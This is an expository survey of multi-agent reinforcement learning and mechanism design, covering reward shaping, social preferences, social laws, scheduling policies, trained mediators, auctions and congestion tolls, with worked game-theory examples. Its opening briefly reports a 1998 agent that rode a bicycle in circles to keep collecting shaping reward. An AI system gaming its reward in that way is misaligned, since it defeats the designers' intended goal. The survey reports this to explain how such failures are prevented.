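Rewards often come late, so a football team rewarded only for scoring will play for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but these can backfire. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards a goal and rode in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

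Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), such as closeness to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Moving away from the goal now costs the agent what it gained by approaching.

This is safe because the extra rewards mostly cancel over a whole run. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second is discounted by γ, so it contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The Φ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do all the later pairs. If the final state has a score of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't change where it started, so the extra reward shifts the total by the same amount whatever the agent does.

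Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended this result from one agent to many, each of which may have its own rewards. They proved that the original and shaped games have the same Nash equilibria. They also proved that, among extra rewards that depend on the states before and after a move, only this form is guaranteed to preserve the equilibria in every game.

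The guarantee preserves bad equilibria as well as good ones, including those that are collective failures. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma starts in one state and ends after one move, so the extra reward in every cell of the payoff table is −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the starting state's score. If that score is 1, every payoff falls by 1. Defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever scores are chosen.

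Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents find when there are several. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, patient agents can settle on permanent defection or on cooperation backed by the threat of retaliation. Shaping could steer them towards cooperation while they learn, but it can't create a cooperative equilibrium in a game that has none.

Reward shaping can also determine whether agents learn anything useful. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained four agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory. Training didn't converge with a reward only for finished items and a small penalty per step, but it did with a reward for each completed task along the way. The factory rewards don't quite meet the conditions of the theorem that potential-based shaping preserves equilibria, because the shaping used γ = 1 while most of the learning used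 0.95. Preserving the equilibria doesn't guarantee that agents will reach them sooner, and Ritz and colleagues note that potential-based shaping can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task and the scores.

### Rewards that count other agents' payoffs

To remove a social dilemma, an edit has to change which action gives an agent the higher reward. A direct way is to add a share w of the other agent's payoff to each agent's own. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if the other agent cooperates, cooperating gives a reward of 2 + 2w and defecting gives 3. If the other agent defects, cooperating gives 3w and defecting gives 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases if w is above ½, though the threshold depends on the game's payoffs. An agent with w above ½ will, however, keep cooperating with a partner that exploits it.

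On the two roads, the effect grows with the weight each agent gives to the others' costs. With a weight of ½, six or seven of the ten agents settle on the second road, and the total cost is 7.6 or 7.9, respectively. With a weight of 1, every agent minimizes the group's total cost, and five settle on the second road, as they do under the difference reward.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compares several other ways of making one agent's reward depend on another's. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when it earns less than another, and usually a smaller one when it earns more. In a scheme called MATE, agents reward each other with tokens of a fixed value. In DRIVE, the paper's own method, an agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies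 with its own average reward minus the reported figure, and both adjust their rewards by that difference. If one agent keeps exploiting another, this swaps their payoffs.

Applied to the same prisoner's dilemma, the formulas give an agent these rewards:

| Reward rule | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Potential-based shaping, starting score 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
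| Own payoff plus 0.6 of the other's | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Inequity aversion (5 for earning less, 0.05 for earning more) | 2 | −15 | 2.85 | 1 |
| Tokens worth 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DRIVE | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Cooperation is at least as good as defection, whatever the other agent does, in three rows: the weight of 0.6, the tokens and DRIVE. Inequity aversion fails with these settings, taken from the experiments, because the penalty for earning more than the other agent is too small to outweigh the gain from defecting. A penalty above ⅓ would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but mutual defection would remain one too because it gives both agents the same reward. The penalty for earning less only makes it riskier to cooperate first.

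Schemes that use fixed amounts can fail when the rewards change in size. If every payoff in the table is ten times larger, defecting against a cooperator earns 29 under the token scheme, while cooperating earns 22. A fixed fine would have the same problem. DRIVE still works because the differences it uses grow with the payoffs. Putting a weight on the other agent's payoff also still works.

The experiments support this. In a coin-collecting game with four agents and an apple-harvesting game with twelve, the token scheme and DRIVE produced the most cooperation while the rewards stayed the same. The researchers then made the rewards grow, shrink or fluctuate during training. Cooperation under the token scheme fell in all but one case, sometimes below the level of agents with no incentives to cooperate. Under DRIVE, it dipped only briefly, when the rewards came close to zero. But DRIVE relies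 on agents to report their rewards truthfully.

Others build social preferences into the agents themselves. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines concern for others' rewards with concern for fairness and tests the combination in two games where the dilemma unfolds over many steps. The figures for inequity aversion suggest why a designer might want both, since fairness alone leaves mutual defection in place, while enough concern for the other agent's payoff removes it.

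### Two agents at a doorway

*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) shows how a designer can fix a case of miscoordination, rather than a social dilemma, by editing what each agent pursues. Two agents start in separate rooms, equally far from the only door between them, and each has a target in the other's room. An agent receives a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for reaching a target. Each agent plans its route as if it were alone, as products from different manufacturers might. They arrive at the door together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

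The researchers tested agents that plan on a map and agents that learn by reinforcement. For the planners, they changed the cost of a step in column x and row y from 1 to

1 − (5/y) · ∛(x/4 − 1).

Each step now carries a penalty of more than 1 to the left of column 4 and less than 1 to the right of it. This changes the shortest routes so that one agent goes around the centre of its room and reaches the door later. Both agents then reached their targets, in 16.8 steps on average (95% confidence interval about 16.1 to 17.5).

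This edit couldn't have been potential-based shaping, because such shaping leaves a single planner's best routes unchanged, and those routes were the problem here.

When both learning agents are equally far from their targets, the edit gives one of them an extra target, a tile off its route that it must visit first. The detour adds two steps, the minimum for any detour on such a grid, and the pair finished in 13 steps in the training runs that converged. Only six of ten random seeds converged, so the edit solved the deadlock but did not make the task reliably learnable.

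In a second task, two agents collect coins arranged in a quarter circle. One agent is equally far from two coins and may head for the one that its partner will reach first. It then follows its partner from coin to coin and never collects any. In the example with five coins, this takes 20 steps. For the planners, the researchers broke the tie by making the penalty for a step rise slightly from row to row (0.55 + 0.05y). For the learners, they changed how an agent measures its distance to a coin. If the partner is on the path, the distance to the partner is added, so the coin seems farther away. In both cases, the agents then divided the coins between them.

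The researchers also generated 20 random layouts with 2 to 12 coins. The chasing appeared in 15 of them, and the edits saved at least four steps on average. The results exclude one of the learners' ten training runs, which failed to converge. The distance rule can still fail when two paths meet only just before a coin, because the agent notices its partner too late.

These edits differ in how much the designer had to know. The cost formula for the doorway is fitted to one map and one pair of starting positions, so a door in another place would probably need another formula. The sloping cost for the coins needs only a rough idea of where the ties occur, and it worked on layouts that the designers hadn't planned for. The learners' distance rule doesn't need even that, but each agent has to see where its partner is. The detour target requires comparing both agents' distances and deciding which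 one goes around. In effect, the designer decided in advance who would go first, whereas a coordinator would decide on the spot.

The agents in these tests also could not adapt to each other, since they planned or trained separately. The results therefore show that a designer who can foresee a clash can prevent it by editing the agents' rewards. They give less evidence about agents that learn together and might learn to take turns on their own.

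### Letting a model or a measurement write the reward

More recent work tries to reduce how much the designer has to know. In *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large multimodal model, which can interpret both images and text, compares what two robots see during training and judges which is contributing more to the team. A statistical method turns many such comparisons into a score for each robot, and the scores serve as potentials for reward shaping.

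In one task, two robots have to pass through a doorway without colliding. The trained robots succeeded in about 52% of simulated attempts, more than with any other method tested. In a real building, two robots succeeded in 16 of 25 runs. All the robots on a team share the same goal, so a good equilibrium already exists and shaping only has to help them find it. However, the result depends on how well the model assesses contributions. The best models agreed with the benchmark's measure of contribution in just over 70% of comparisons, and most mistakes occurred when all the robots were facing a wall.

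Scores that change during training can also break the theoretical guarantee. The extra rewards cancel only if a state has the same score when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. Bahrpeyma gives the example of a designer who gradually reduces the weight of the shaping reward. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by a falling weight breaks the guarantee, whereas multiplying each score by the weight at that moment preserves it. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed they could turn any advice into scores that preserve the guarantee, but later work showed that their method can change the optimal behaviour. Correcting the method removed much of its benefit.

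None of the methods Bahrpeyma reviews for changing shaping rewards both adjusts the reward according to measured performance and keeps the exact guarantee that the equilibria won't change. The review doesn't cover the whole field, and the two aims aren't known to be incompatible. In a social dilemma, a designer doesn't want this guarantee anyway, so they can learn a reward that changes the equilibria.

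Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, edit the rewards of two agents that harvest apples from a shared tree and can exhaust it. They record many runs and score how well the group copes with a disruption. The score combines how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how equally the agents share them and how long an agent waits between meals. It uses a harmonic mean, so one bad result lowers it sharply. Results of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. They then search for a reward function that gives higher totals to the runs with better scores, and train new agents on it.

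The researchers compared agents that had only their individual reward, only the learned reward, or a mixture of the two. Agents with the mixture exhausted the tree less often and kept up their harvest after disruptions. The designer no longer has to know which actions protect the tree, but still has to choose the four measures. If one of them poorly reflects the group's welfare, the learned reward will have the same flaw.

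## What can a coordinator achieve without changing anyone's objective?

A designer can clear a blocked doorway without touching either agent's rewards, simply by announcing who goes first. Suppose that two agents each choose to go or wait, with these payoffs for the row agent and then the column agent:

| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Wait** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

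Either agent going first is a Nash equilibrium, and the payoffs in the table favour neither order. If the agents can't tell their roles apart, the only equilibrium in which they behave alike has each of them going with probability 2/3. They then get through on four attempts in nine, and each receives an average payoff of 2/3.

The rule "northbound traffic goes first" solves the problem because neither agent gains by breaking it. If the northbound agent goes, the southbound one gets 1 by waiting and 0 by going. If the southbound agent waits, the northbound one gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting. The rule relies on the agents' directions of travel, which don't affect their payoffs. Any other difference between them would work, as long as both agents can see it and apply the same rule to it. The cars trained on American and Indian driving rules failed because they applied different rules.

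### Traffic lights and private advice

The northbound rule always gives southbound agents the lower payoff. A traffic light that is green for each direction half the time produces the same total payoff but gives every agent 1.5 on average. An agent facing a red light knows that the other has a green one, so it gets 1 by waiting and 0 by going. It therefore has a reason to obey even without fines.

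The traffic light produces a correlated equilibrium, a concept the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A coordinator picks a combination of actions at random, with probabilities everyone knows, and tells each agent only its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can do better by departing from its instruction, given what it can infer from that instruction about the others' actions and assuming the others follow theirs.

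A traffic light shows each driver exactly what the other should do, but an adviser can sometimes get better results by revealing less. Suppose two drivers are merging into one lane. If both yield, each gets a payoff of 5. If only one pushes ahead, that driver gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both push ahead, they crash and get 0. Taking turns to push ahead gives each driver an average of 4.

Now an adviser picks one of three plans with equal probability: both drivers yield, only the first pushes, or only the second pushes. It tells each driver only that driver's part. For a driver told to yield, the other is equally likely to yield or push, so yielding gives an average of 3.5 and pushing gives 3. A driver told to push knows that the other will yield, so pushing gives 6 and yielding gives 5. Both therefore follow the advice, and each averages about 4.33.

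Advice has no such effect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever it learns about the other agent from an instruction, so no correlated equilibrium includes cooperation. Drivers choosing between the two roads would likewise ignore a navigation service that sent them to the first road. Advice can change an agent's choice only if the agent's best action depends on what others do.

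### Social laws

A designer who can forbid some actions has more power. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) call a restriction a "social law" if a designer fixes it in advance and every agent's programmer can rely on it. Their example is a Stanford project that planned to put about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different people, in one building. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and a central controller that had to settle every encounter might receive too many requests. If every robot keeps to the right, they avoid head-on collisions without exchanging messages.

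The familiar rule of giving way to the right can still fail. If four robots reach a crossing at the same time from four directions, each waits for the one on its right and none of them moves. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore designed traffic laws for robots on an n by n grid and proved what the laws guarantee.

The simplest traffic law sends every robot around a single loop through every cell of an n-by-n grid. It prevents collisions even if the robots have no sensors, but a robot may need about n² steps to reach a neighboring cell. A more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternating directions and first-come, first-served junctions. Under this law, robots must be able to detect others one cell away, and they follow a fixed procedure inside each block. When there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps alone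 takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps can therefore take about three times as long. But the extra time is mostly waiting, which uses no energy in this model, so long trips use hardly any more energy than on an empty grid.

A stricter law makes other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer ways to reach its own goals. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a law that balances predictability and freedom is NP-complete in general, so no known method is guaranteed to find one quickly for a large system. But the designer has to find the law only once, while agents plan their routes repeatedly.

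*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off when actions have uncertain results. Let E be what an agent would expect to earn under a law if the others did nothing. Let α be the share of E that the agent is sure to keep when all agents obey the law and each plans as if it were alone. The law then guarantees the agent α · E. For example, a speed limit of 10 miles per hour might give a high α but a low E.

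In their smallest example, two agents start in opposite corners of a 2 by 2 grid and want to swap places. Each gets 1 for arriving and 0 if they collide. Without a law, neither can guarantee itself more than 0, because the other might go through the same corner. If a law allows only clockwise moves, they go through different corners and both get 1.

The researchers also tested a law against moving fast. A fast step cost 1 but could put the agent in the wrong cell, a slow step cost 2 and always worked, and a collision cost 100. When agents passed each other in opposite lanes and fast steps failed 20% or 40% of the time, the law improved the guaranteed result. When agents swapped corners under the clockwise rule, the law helped on short grids but hurt on long ones. If fast steps never failed, the law only added cost.

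These guarantees assume that every agent obeys. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) calls unconditional obedience a basic assumption of the field and relaxing it an urgent problem. Tennenholtz (1998) had already pointed out that some laws may be irrational to follow if different people design the agents. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* also notes that an agent might do better by breaking a law that all the others obey.

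How much enforcement a coordinator's law needs depends on the law. A driver who keeps left while everyone else keeps right is in danger too, so a law to keep right needs little enforcement. A law that let only half the drivers use the second road would need more, because the other drivers would gain by breaking it. An authority would need barriers or fines to stop them, and fines change the drivers' objectives.

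### Scheduling policies

A coordinator can also control the order in which agents are served. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati study a setting where each job's owner chooses one of several identical machines and wants the job to finish as early as possible. The designer has to fix every machine's scheduling policy before knowing which jobs will arrive, and a machine's schedule can depend only on the jobs sent to it. The designer aims to make the last job finish early, rather than to minimize the sum of all finishing times.

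Suppose there are two machines, two 3-hour jobs and three 2-hour jobs, and each machine runs its longest jobs first. The 3-hour jobs choose different machines, because each can then start at once. A 2-hour job follows on each machine and finishes after 5 hours. The third 2-hour job finishes after 7 hours on either machine.

The best schedule takes 6 hours, with both 3-hour jobs on one machine and the three 2-hour jobs on the other. But the second 3-hour job would switch to the other machine, where it would run first and finish after 3 hours instead of 6. The ratio of 7/6 is the worst possible for two machines under this policy. For m machines, Christodoulou and colleagues prove that the worst ratio is 4/3 − 1/(3m), provided that the policy also breaks ties.

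Ties matter because agents can choose the same machine when several look equally good. If ten identical jobs choose at random between ten identical machines, some machines get several jobs and others get none. No job can improve its average result by choosing differently, so this is an equilibrium. In such equilibria, the ratio grows without limit as machines are added, but slowly, roughly as log m / log log m for m machines.

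Each machine breaks the ties by holding a finished job for a tiny extra time. With nine machines, for example, machine 8 could release jobs only at times whose last decimal digit is 8, so a job due at 1.362 hours would leave at 1.368. Each job then has a different finishing time on every machine, so it has one best choice, and the game has only one equilibrium.

Christodoulou and colleagues describe delays and priorities as changing the players' objectives without payments. But a job's owner still wants an early finish, and the priorities change only who waits for whom. The delays are more like a toll that takes time instead of money, but the designer can make them as short as desired.

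Delays that treat all users alike can be much less effective than priorities. Suppose three users pass through three stages, each with two roads. The first road takes no time for one or two users, but an hour if all three use it. The second always takes an hour. In the best arrangement, a different user takes the second road at each stage, so each loses one hour in total. But if all three always take the first road, each loses three hours, and nobody can save time by switching.

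Adding delays for everybody can't rule out a bad result, because at least one user loses an hour at each stage, and it can be the same user every time. If the first road served the users one after another, only the last would lose an hour. Changing the order at each stage so that each user is last once would reduce the worst loss from 3 hours to 1.

### What a machine has to know

Scheduling is harder when each machine suits different jobs. Suppose job A takes 1 minute on the first machine and 1,000 minutes on the second, while job B takes 1,000 minutes on the first and 1 minute on the second. If each job is on the wrong machine, both finish after 1,000 minutes. If each machine runs its longest job first, neither job will move, because it would have to wait for the other and would finish after 1,001 minutes. If they swapped machines, both would finish after 1 minute. Replacing 1,000 with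 a larger number can make the ratio between these two finishing times arbitrarily large.

Running the shortest job first solves this case, since either job could move to its better machine and run immediately. But the rule fails in other cases. Suppose one job takes 59 minutes on the first machine or 60 on the second, while another takes 60 minutes and can run only on the first. The flexible job chooses the first machine to save a minute, and the other job finishes after 119 minutes. If the flexible job had chosen the second machine, both would have finished after 60 minutes.

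Scheduling policies can do better if they use information about how long each job would take on other machines. *Efficient coordination mechanisms for unrelated machine scheduling* (Caragiannis, 2018) compares policies with and without this information. *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling* (Caragiannis and Fanelli, 2016) adds a policy called DCOORD. The ratios below are again for the time at which the last job finishes.

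| Policy | Processing times the machine uses | Worst ratio with m machines | Does an equilibrium always exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest first | Its own | No limit | No |
| Shortest first | Its own | Grows like m | Yes |
| Priority by how well the job suits the machine | Those on all machines | Grows like log m | No |
| DCOORD | Those on all machines | Grows at most like log m | Yes |

Under the third policy, each machine ranks jobs by their time on that machine divided by their shortest time on any machine. *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (2025) reviews the finding that this ranking may leave no equilibrium, in which case jobs can keep changing machines.

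DCOORD uses the same ratio more gradually. A job finishes later, relative to the machine's total load, if it would run much faster elsewhere. The machine may have to run jobs in parallel or stand idle to produce these finishing times. The best equilibrium under DCOORD is also within a constant factor of the optimum, however many machines there are.

More information can't eliminate the loss. If machines run jobs one at a time without interruption, no policy based only on local times can avoid a ratio that grows like m, and no policy that uses times from all machines can do better than log m. Caragiannis and Fanelli cite a result that the ratio must grow at least like log m / log log m under any policy that doesn't use randomness, even one that interrupts jobs.

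The choice of goal matters as much as the information the machines have. In *Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms*, Cole, Correa and colleagues (2010) study the sum of finishing times, weighted by each job's importance. Machines that use only these weights and their own processing times can keep the ratio of the worst equilibrium to the optimum below a fixed number, however many machines there are. Running jobs in order of length divided by weight, lowest first, keeps the ratio to at most 4. Sharing each machine's capacity among its jobs in proportion to weight lowers this bound to 2.618, and a suitable random order lowers it to about 2.13.

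Sharing does better even though it makes some jobs on a given machine finish later. Suppose a 1-hour job and a 2-hour job of equal weight choose the same machine. If the short job runs first, they finish after 1 and 3 hours. If they share the machine equally, they finish after 2 and 3 hours. The short job's extra hour equals the delay its presence causes the long job. Cole and colleagues show that, under both sharing and the random order, each job's extra delay equals the delay it causes other jobs, when delays are weighted by the jobs' importance. The extra delay acts as a marginal-cost toll, which gives jobs a better reason to choose another machine. Unlike a money toll, the extra time is a real loss, but the improvement in the jobs' choices outweighs it in the worst case.

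### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

Scheduling policies leave every choice of machine to the agents. A mediator can also make the choice itself, for agents that agree to this. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that it cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. Delegating adds a row and a column to the usual table:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
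|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than cooperating or defecting alone. It gives the same result as defecting if the other agent acts alone, and a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if the other agent also delegates. The original payoffs are unchanged. The mediator succeeds where advice failed because it acts only once it knows who has delegated, and an agent that has delegated can't then defect.

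Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by being the only one to delegate. But it loses nothing either, so agents can safely escape mutual defection by occasionally trying delegation.

### Training a mediator

In longer games, nobody may know in advance what the mediator should do. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator alongside selfish learning agents. They first rewarded it with the sum of its clients' rewards, which was enough to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Without the mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, each agent delegated about 96% of the time, and the mediator cooperated about 98% of the time when both delegated.

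In a group of three, one agent can free-ride on the other two. Each agent can contribute one unit to a pool, which doubles in value and is then shared equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that maximizes only its clients' total gain will contribute on behalf of any two agents who delegate to it, so the third gains more by not delegating.

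Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints. An agent that delegates must expect at least as much as it would get by acting alone, and an agent that stays out must not expect more than it would get by joining. In the three-agent game, the best mediator satisfies both by contributing only 75% of the time when it has two clients. The third agent then expects ¾ · 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as it would get by joining.

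During training, the mediator gives extra weight to the reward of any client that would do better alone, and negative weight to the reward of any outsider that does better by staying out. The designer still edits a reward, but only the mediator's. With two clients, the trained mediator contributed 77% of the time, close to the theoretical 75%. The table gives the average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

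| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator trained only for its clients' total | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

An agent may also refuse to delegate to a mediator that treats it badly. Ivanov and colleagues tested this in the same prisoner's dilemma as above, but gave the second agent an extra action that leaves it with 0 and gives the first agent 5. Mutual cooperation yields a total of only 4, so a mediator trained only for total welfare learned to choose the extra action for the second agent. That agent could get at least 1 by defecting on its own, so it almost never delegated. The game ended in mutual defection, with a total of 2.

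With the constraints, the mediator could sacrifice the second agent only part of the time. If it did so half the time and cooperated for both agents otherwise, the second agent would average 1, just enough to make delegating no worse than defecting, and the total would average 4.5. The trained mediator chose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice about 40%. Both agents delegated at least 98% of the time, and the total was about 4.35.

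Agents may accept an occasional loss if they have to commit to a mediator for longer. In a two-round game, mutual cooperation gave the first agent −1 in the first round and 2 in the second, while mutual defection gave 0 in each. The first agent delegated to the mediator in the first round only about 1% of the time when agents could decide each round separately. This rose to 99% when they had to commit to both rounds at once, because the agent could expect a total of 1. Longer commitments give the mediator more power, but agents can no longer leave after a bad round.

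The games were small, the researchers knew the best outcomes in advance, and they didn't compare the mediator with other methods. The results show that a mediator can learn to attract clients, but they give little evidence about how well it would work in a complicated setting.

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer et al., 2021) addresses a different risk, that the mediator will use its clients to punish anyone who stays out, as it does in many theoretical designs. On a restaurant booking site, for example, it might send all its clients to the one restaurant that an outsider has chosen, spoiling the evening for everyone. In the paper's alternative, each agent names the action it would take alone. The mediator then looks for the best change for those who delegate, provided that none of them ends up worse off than if they had all acted alone.

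In randomly generated games with more agents or actions, few agents delegated to the punishing mediator, and the alternative produced higher total payoffs. Delegating to the alternative is provably never worse than staying out in two-player games, but in larger games an agent may do better by staying out. McAleer and colleagues also found that agents stopped delegating when the mediator had the wrong information about their preferences, which limited the damage from its mistakes. They consider advice weaker than mediation because agents can ignore it, but note that advice can be given in many settings where nobody can act for the agents.

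### An auction for one slot

A coordinator can use a market to find out who should get a scarce resource when it doesn't know what the resource is worth to each agent. Suppose three delivery firms want the same slot at a loading dock, which is worth 10 to the first, 7 to the second and 4 to the third. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all bid what the slot is worth to them, the first firm wins and pays 7.

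This price is the loss the winner causes the others. Without the first firm, the second would have won the slot, which is worth 7 to it. The losing firms pay nothing, because their presence doesn't change what anyone else receives. If there were two identical slots, the first two firms would win and each would pay 4, because each keeps the third firm from getting one.

No firm can gain by bidding dishonestly. If the first firm bids more than 10, it still pays 7. If it bids less than 7, it loses a slot that would have gained it 3. The second firm could win only by bidding more than 10, and would then pay 10 for a slot worth 7 to it.

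The general version is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, present as a way to charge learning agents for social harm. The coordinator collects each agent's valuation of every possible outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total. An agent's payment is

(the best total the others could have had without it) − (the total they actually get).

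An agent's gain after paying is therefore the group's total minus the best total without that agent. For the winning firm, this is 10 − 7 = 3. The difference reward has the same form, but it keeps the other agents' actions fixed when the agent is removed, while the auction uses the actions that would be best without that agent.

The payment also serves the same purpose as a marginal-cost toll, but the coordinator calculates it from the bids and so has to collect everyone's valuations. Cole and colleagues consider this need for global information the main drawback compared with scheduling policies, which use only information about the jobs on each machine.

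Ng and colleagues explain that a regulator who sets a tax has to know the price of the harm, whereas one who issues tradable permits sets the amount and lets trading determine the price. On the two roads, an authority could issue enough permits for half the drivers to use the second road. A permit would save its owner half an hour, so if all drivers valued time equally, its price would settle at the value of half an hour, the same as the marginal-cost toll. The authority wouldn't need to know what an hour is worth to drivers, but it would still have to know that half of them should take the second road.

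## Can prices match central control, and when does theory favour one?

With unlimited computing time, a planner who assigns every driver a route can do at least as well as an authority that only sets tolls, because the planner can find the best arrangement and impose it. But with a finite number of drivers, finding that arrangement can take an impractical amount of computation. Paccagnan and Gairing proved that when computing time is limited, the planner has no advantage in the worst case. Tolls that a computer can calculate efficiently give the same guarantee as the best efficient algorithm for assigning every driver. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

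### The limit on any planner

When each road takes as many hours as it has users, the guarantee is the factor of 2 mentioned earlier. A smaller factor is hard to guarantee because users may have to match their choices, and a mismatch adds a lot of travel time.

Suppose there are four roads, A, B, C and D. The first user needs either A and B or A and C, and the second needs either C and D or B and D. If the first takes A and B and the second takes C and D, every road has one user and the total is 4 hours. The same is true if the first takes A and C and the second takes B and D. Any other combination puts both users on one road and leaves another empty, so the total is 6 hours: 4 on the shared road and 1 on each of the other two. In larger versions with h users, the total time for a complete mismatch is about 2 − 1/h times that for a match, and this ratio approaches 2 as h grows.

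Two users can easily find a match in one game. Paccagnan and Gairing link many such games, so that each user's single choice determines its roads in several of them at once. Deciding whether the users can match in every game is then NP-hard, even if the only alternative is a complete mismatch in almost every game. An efficient algorithm that always came within a factor below 2 of the optimum could tell these cases apart, so none exists unless P = NP, which nobody has ruled out.

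### A toll that reaches the limit

The toll comes from the easier problem mentioned earlier, in which a planner can split one user across several routes and a road with an average of v users counts as v² + v hours. The solution gives each road a planned number of users v, which may not be a whole number. When the travel time on each road in hours equals its number of users, Paccagnan and Gairing's formula reduces to a fixed toll worth v hours. When travel time rises more steeply with the number of users, the toll also varies with traffic.

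The proof for the simple case starts at an equilibrium, where each of the x users on a road faces a cost of x + v there. No user would gain by switching to a route drawn at random from the plan, on which each road would cost at most x + 1 + v. Adding this up over all users shows that the sum of x(x + v) over all roads is at most the sum of v(x + 1 + v). The xv terms cancel, so the total travel time, the sum of x², is at most the sum of v² + v. The plan minimises this last sum, so it is no larger than the same sum for the best whole-number arrangement. For any whole number n, n² + n is at most 2n², so the total travel time at equilibrium is at most twice that of the best arrangement.

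This toll also solves the two-user game in which the marginal-cost toll left both users on the detour. The plan puts one user on each direct road, so those roads carry a toll of 1 and the others are free. Staying on the detour now costs 3 + 1 = 4, while switching to the direct road costs 2 + 1 = 3.

The guarantee also covers users who learn by trial and error, as long as each does about as well on average as it would have done with its best single route. One of the best efficient methods of central control is therefore for a planner to simulate such learners, charge them the tolls in the simulation, and impose the best arrangement they reach.

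### Where a planner can still do better

The theorem assumes that the authority knows how travel time on each road depends on traffic and which routes each user can take. It also assumes that users respond to the sum of travel time and toll, and that money is worth the same to all of them. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) studies how a designer could instead learn the right tolls for a large crowd by observing the equilibrium that follows each set of tolls tried.

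The theorem compares worst cases, so it doesn't show which fix is better on a given road. For the ten learning agents and their two roads, a planner can find the best total, 7.5, by trying all eleven splits. The formula's toll of 0.45 on the second road leads to the same total, although the guarantee only ruled out totals above 15.

In other cases, the planner does better. Ten identical users facing ten identical roads may all choose at random, and equal tolls don't prevent this. If each road takes as many hours as it has users, random choice gives an expected total travel time of 19 hours, while a planner who sends one user down each road achieves 10. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (Fischer, Gairing and Paccagnan, 2023) proves that no intervention that treats identical users alike can improve on the worst-case factor, however much computing power it uses. A planner avoids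 the problem by treating identical users differently, as the rule for northbound traffic did at the doorway.

Fischer and colleagues also extended the theorem to users who take up different amounts of road, such as cars and trucks. The limit can then be higher. If every road takes one hour plus an hour for each unit of traffic, the limit is 1.5 when every user takes up one unit and 2 when users can be any size. The fixed hour is small compared with the delay that very large users cause.

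A planner might also exploit the shape of a real road network. Paccagnan and Gairing's tolls keep their guarantee on such networks. But their hardness proof uses more general games, and they leave open whether the same limit applies to road networks.

### Setting a price or a quantity under uncertainty

An authority that has to guess costs also needs to know what happens if it guesses wrong. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman studied a planner who wants a firm to produce a good and can either set a price or order a quantity. The good can be clean air, so the analysis also covers pollution limits.

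If the planner knew the firm's costs, the choice wouldn't matter. The best output is the one at which an extra unit costs as much as it is worth, and the planner can order that output or offer that amount per unit. With uncertain costs, the planner has to commit before the firm finds out what production costs. The expected advantage of the price over the order is then

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

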